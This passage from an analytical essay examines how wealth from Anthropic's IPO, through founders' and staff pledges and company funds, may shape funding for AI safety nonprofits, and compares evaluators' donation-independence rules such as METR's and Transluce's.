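The same percentages at $1.5 trillion would give $151 billion. That is too high because of dilution, which means that existing holders own a smaller fraction of a company each time it issues new shares. It is safer to count the shares themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings at the end of September, which add up to about 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. That works out at about 1.3% of the company each after the listing. At $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, their pledge is worth

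1.70bn × 80% × $87.64 ≈ $119bn

So even after dilution, the pledge is worth about three times what it was in March. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three more sources of charitable money from the company and its staff. At the same share price, they compare as follows:

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $119bn | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
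| Staff pledges | $21bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | $49bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable |

The founders' pledges are the largest of these and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed for investors, calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund and hasn't yet explained in detail how it will run the fund. Staff can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let people set money aside for charity now and choose the recipients later. These funds have no deadline for paying the money out.

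Much of the money will probably go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But the funders on Manifund's list expected to give AI safety only about $1.85 billion in 2026. If the founders alone gave 1% of their pledges to AI safety in one year, that would be more than Coefficient Giving expected to give.

Some employees have had cash since February, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. At least one AI safety organisation relied on donations from AI company staff before that. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

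Anthropic itself has announced about $440 million in gifts this year. They include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco area. The other $40 million went to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The research on jobs could produce findings that embarrass AI companies, but none of these gifts is meant to pay for scrutiny of Anthropic. Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich, said that AI companies can't be responsible for defining their own altruistic mandate (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*).

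The OpenAI Foundation is a different kind of donor, because it controls the company that its wealth comes from. It appoints the company's directors, and when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all the foundation's own directors sat on the company's board. The foundation then held about 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

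The foundation's expected $250 million for 2026 would make it the second-largest funder on Manifund's list. It doesn't take general applications, so a critic of OpenAI would need an invitation from people who help run OpenAI. An ordinary employee with OpenAI stock seems much more likely to fund such a critic.

### Nobody has to give an order

Soon after Transformer's article appeared, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donations from Anthropic's staff could weaken criticism of the company without anyone intending it. The effective altruism movement had persuaded people that AI safety was important, and some of them took jobs at AI companies. Those companies became very valuable, and their now wealthy employees are donating to the movement's non-profits, including some that evaluate the companies.

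On this account, employees give to work they find sensible. They are likely to approve of tests that feed into Anthropic's safety policy, research that makes its models more reliable, and moderate proposals for regulation. They are less likely to approve of a campaign to stop the company. Because they share colleagues, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success, their separate choices will tend to favour the same groups. The writer accepted that some staff would disagree, and claimed only that enough would agree to affect who gets money.

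A commenter pointed out that the selection starts even earlier. People who think Anthropic should close are unlikely to work there, so few of them will own its shares.

The writer compared the situation to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to publish a finding that a drug doesn't work. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a drug company can cut off the money with one decision, while thousands of AI company employees would each have to decide to stop giving. The writer recognised that the step from many individual preferences to a captured field was the weakest part of the argument.

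Pledging stock to charity also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Between 19 and 23 November, the price fell from roughly $95 to $87.64. By Canelakes' figures, that cut the combined value of the staff's pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund by about $12 billion, more than six times what the listed AI safety funders expected to give in all of 2026. An employee who plans to spend every dollar on malaria nets can sincerely believe that a damaging report about Anthropic will lead to deaths, and may find the conflict harder to notice than someone who plans to spend the money on themselves.

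Anthropic's revised safety policy recommends outside reviews and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy work, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviews. He also argued for ways of reducing risk that don't slow companies down. That strategy is defensible, though to critics it looks like motivated reasoning. A donor who adopts it has little reason to fund groups that want to slow the companies down.

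### The predictions so far

The forum writer made three predictions for the next five years. It is too early to judge them properly. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the grants made by late November 2026 mainly show how things stood before the money arrived.

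The writer expected Anthropic stock to supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits. If other funders keep giving $1.85 billion a year, donations from Anthropic stock would have to reach an amount x, where

x / (1.85 + x) = 0.4

so x is about $1.23 billion a year. That is less than 1% of what the staff's pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund are worth together, so the prediction could easily come true within five years. The answer also depends on how people count Moskovitz's shares. If they pay for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, Anthropic stock is already more important than the staff's donations suggest. Alexander Berger has said that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving, and Protos hadn't checked a widely read accusation that they indirectly pay for the evaluation of Anthropic.

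The second prediction was that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the whole field. The funding on Manifund's list roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Even if PauseAI US raised the $1 million it hoped for in 2026, up from a budget of $440,000, it would have grown more slowly. This fits the prediction, but Anthropic's staff can hardly have caused the difference, because most of the field's growth came from Coefficient Giving.

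The writer's third prediction was that METR, which refuses donations from company staff, would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found substantial money from governments or others outside the industry. In August, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That is about four times the roughly $17 million it was to receive from the Audacious Project, a donors' initiative, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR found other funders, so its growth doesn't contradict the prediction.

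METR's case does support one of the counterforces the writer acknowledged, growing government funding and donations from foundations outside effective altruism. METR's supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. But METR is famous, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly recommended it as an evaluator, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of a small group that Anthropic's leaders would prefer to ignore.

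The writer also said the whole argument would be proved wrong if, in five years, more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and the field's findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

### Thousands of donors or a few advisers

The best reason to welcome staff donations is that so many people can make them. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them take part in its donation programme, that makes about 2,650 donors with an average of $8 million each, before the company's match. (Early employees probably have far more than that, and recent ones far less.) If only one donor in a thousand wanted to fund a particular critic, and they all decided separately, the chance that at least one would do so is

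1 − 0.999²⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 93%

One average donor could fund the researcher's $200,000 budget for 40 years, and 0.1% of the staff's pledges would cover PauseAI US's old budget for nearly 50. So it wouldn't matter much if most employees disliked a critic, as long as a few didn't. Most of the 2,650 would never hear about a rude blog post, and they would find it hard to act together to punish the author.

Staff don't always share their employers' opinions. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's workers sided with a direct competitor over their own leadership in their political donations. This shows that people will spend money against their bosses' wishes while still working for them.

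By contrast, Anthropic's own staff have donated to politicians backed by a group that Anthropic funds. By March they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Valerie Foushee, according to Transformer. The group, Public First Action, was backing both Bores and Foushee. The staff may have agreed with their company that AI needs regulation, and a stricter law could cost Anthropic money. But these donations don't show that employees will fund people whom Anthropic opposes.

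Insiders could be unusually good at choosing critics, because they know which safety claims deserve checking. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry, but he also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Former employees might be the most promising donors, because they have no job to lose and, once they have sold their shares, needn't worry about the company's share price.

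A critic still has to find these people, and most are busy. Many will give through an adviser or a pooled fund, which combines several donors' money and chooses grants for them. Open Philanthropy usually advised AI safety donors rather than pooling their money. When it became Coefficient Giving, it reorganised into funds for particular subjects, including AI safety, which other donors can join. Many Anthropic employees will soon be able to afford the $250,000 a year it looks for from each donor. It had already raised over $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing.

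Pooling can help an unpopular project because no single donor has to answer for the grant. But it also gives one group of grantmakers control over all the pooled money. If all 2,650 employees relied on three advisers, each with a one-in-five chance of supporting the critic, the critic's chance of getting funded would fall from 93% to 49%, the same as with three ordinary funders. If they all relied on Coefficient Giving, the critic would gain at most one new chance, and none if Coefficient Giving had already refused.

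Berger said in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role, as Pollard reported. Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. EA Funds is also preparing for the new money. Its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropy. EA Funds expects the field to run short of organisations rather than money. If that happens, critics could benefit even if the new donors all have similar tastes, because funders with more money than good projects can't be so choosy.

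### What donation rules stop and what they miss

An organisation that wants to criticise AI companies can protect itself by refusing their money, limiting it or disclosing it:

| Organisation | Rule | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, or from frontier company staff or at their direction | A company or employee withdrawing a gift after a bad evaluation | Undirected gifts to pooled funds, investors' money, free access to models |
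| Tarbell Center | No money from frontier AI companies or their staff | Direct pressure on reporters from the companies they cover | Pooled funds, investors' money, reliance on Coefficient Giving |
| Transluce | Accepts both with limits, and publishes the shares | Hidden dependence, editorial control by donors and bans on particular research | Donors' power to stop giving |
| Epoch AI | Accepts company money and lists donations of $70,000 or more | Large secret donations | Smaller donations, and influence from the donors on the list |
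| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on staff donations in March 2026 | Nothing that outsiders can check | Any gift they don't privately refuse |

METR now says it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", but it used to be less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such donations stayed below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives, and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it had generally been stricter.

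The words "at the direction of" mean an employee can't ask a foundation to pass money on to METR. But METR's funders include pooled funds run by Longview and the German group Effektiv Spenden, and the rule allows an employee's money to reach METR through such a fund if the fund's managers choose the grant. For example, if an Anthropic employee contributed $1 million of a pooled fund's $10 million without asking for anything, and the managers later gave METR $2 million, about $200,000 of that grant would come from the employee.

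Giving through a pooled fund is much safer than a direct gift, since an Anthropic employee can't take the money back from METR after a harsh report. But the fund's managers may want the employee to give again next year and start to avoid groups that might annoy people at Anthropic, much as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers once deferred to Open Philanthropy. A pooled fund could protect its grantees by publishing how much of its money comes from AI company staff, as Transluce does.

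METR's rule doesn't cover early investors either, so METR can accept grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends from Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money. An early investor can therefore pay for METR's work, while a junior employee with a few thousand shares can't. This makes some sense because METR doesn't judge investors' work, but an investor may have far more money at stake in the company.

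Transluce's approach lets readers judge the risk for themselves. It also designed its policy to fit an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. But disclosure doesn't replace lost income. If Anthropic's staff had stopped giving in 2025, Transluce's other supporters would have had to give 47% more to make up the difference. Readers also can't tell from a percentage whether the money came from fifty employees or one, which greatly affects how easily it could disappear.

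A strict ban on money from AI companies and their staff makes an organisation more dependent on its remaining funders. Tarbell's rule protects its reporting on AI companies but leaves it relying almost entirely on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI accepts company money, and Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, about a third of the three-year grant announced the month before. Money from an AI company might be a useful alternative for someone at Epoch who wanted to criticise Coefficient Giving.

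None of these rules deals with access. AI companies let METR use their models for free in its tests. This autumn Anthropic also gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly what it removed and whether it agreed. But evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

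METR's terms are far better for a critic than those. Even so, before Anthropic announced the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The essay also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. If METR loses a donor, it can look for another, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's systems.
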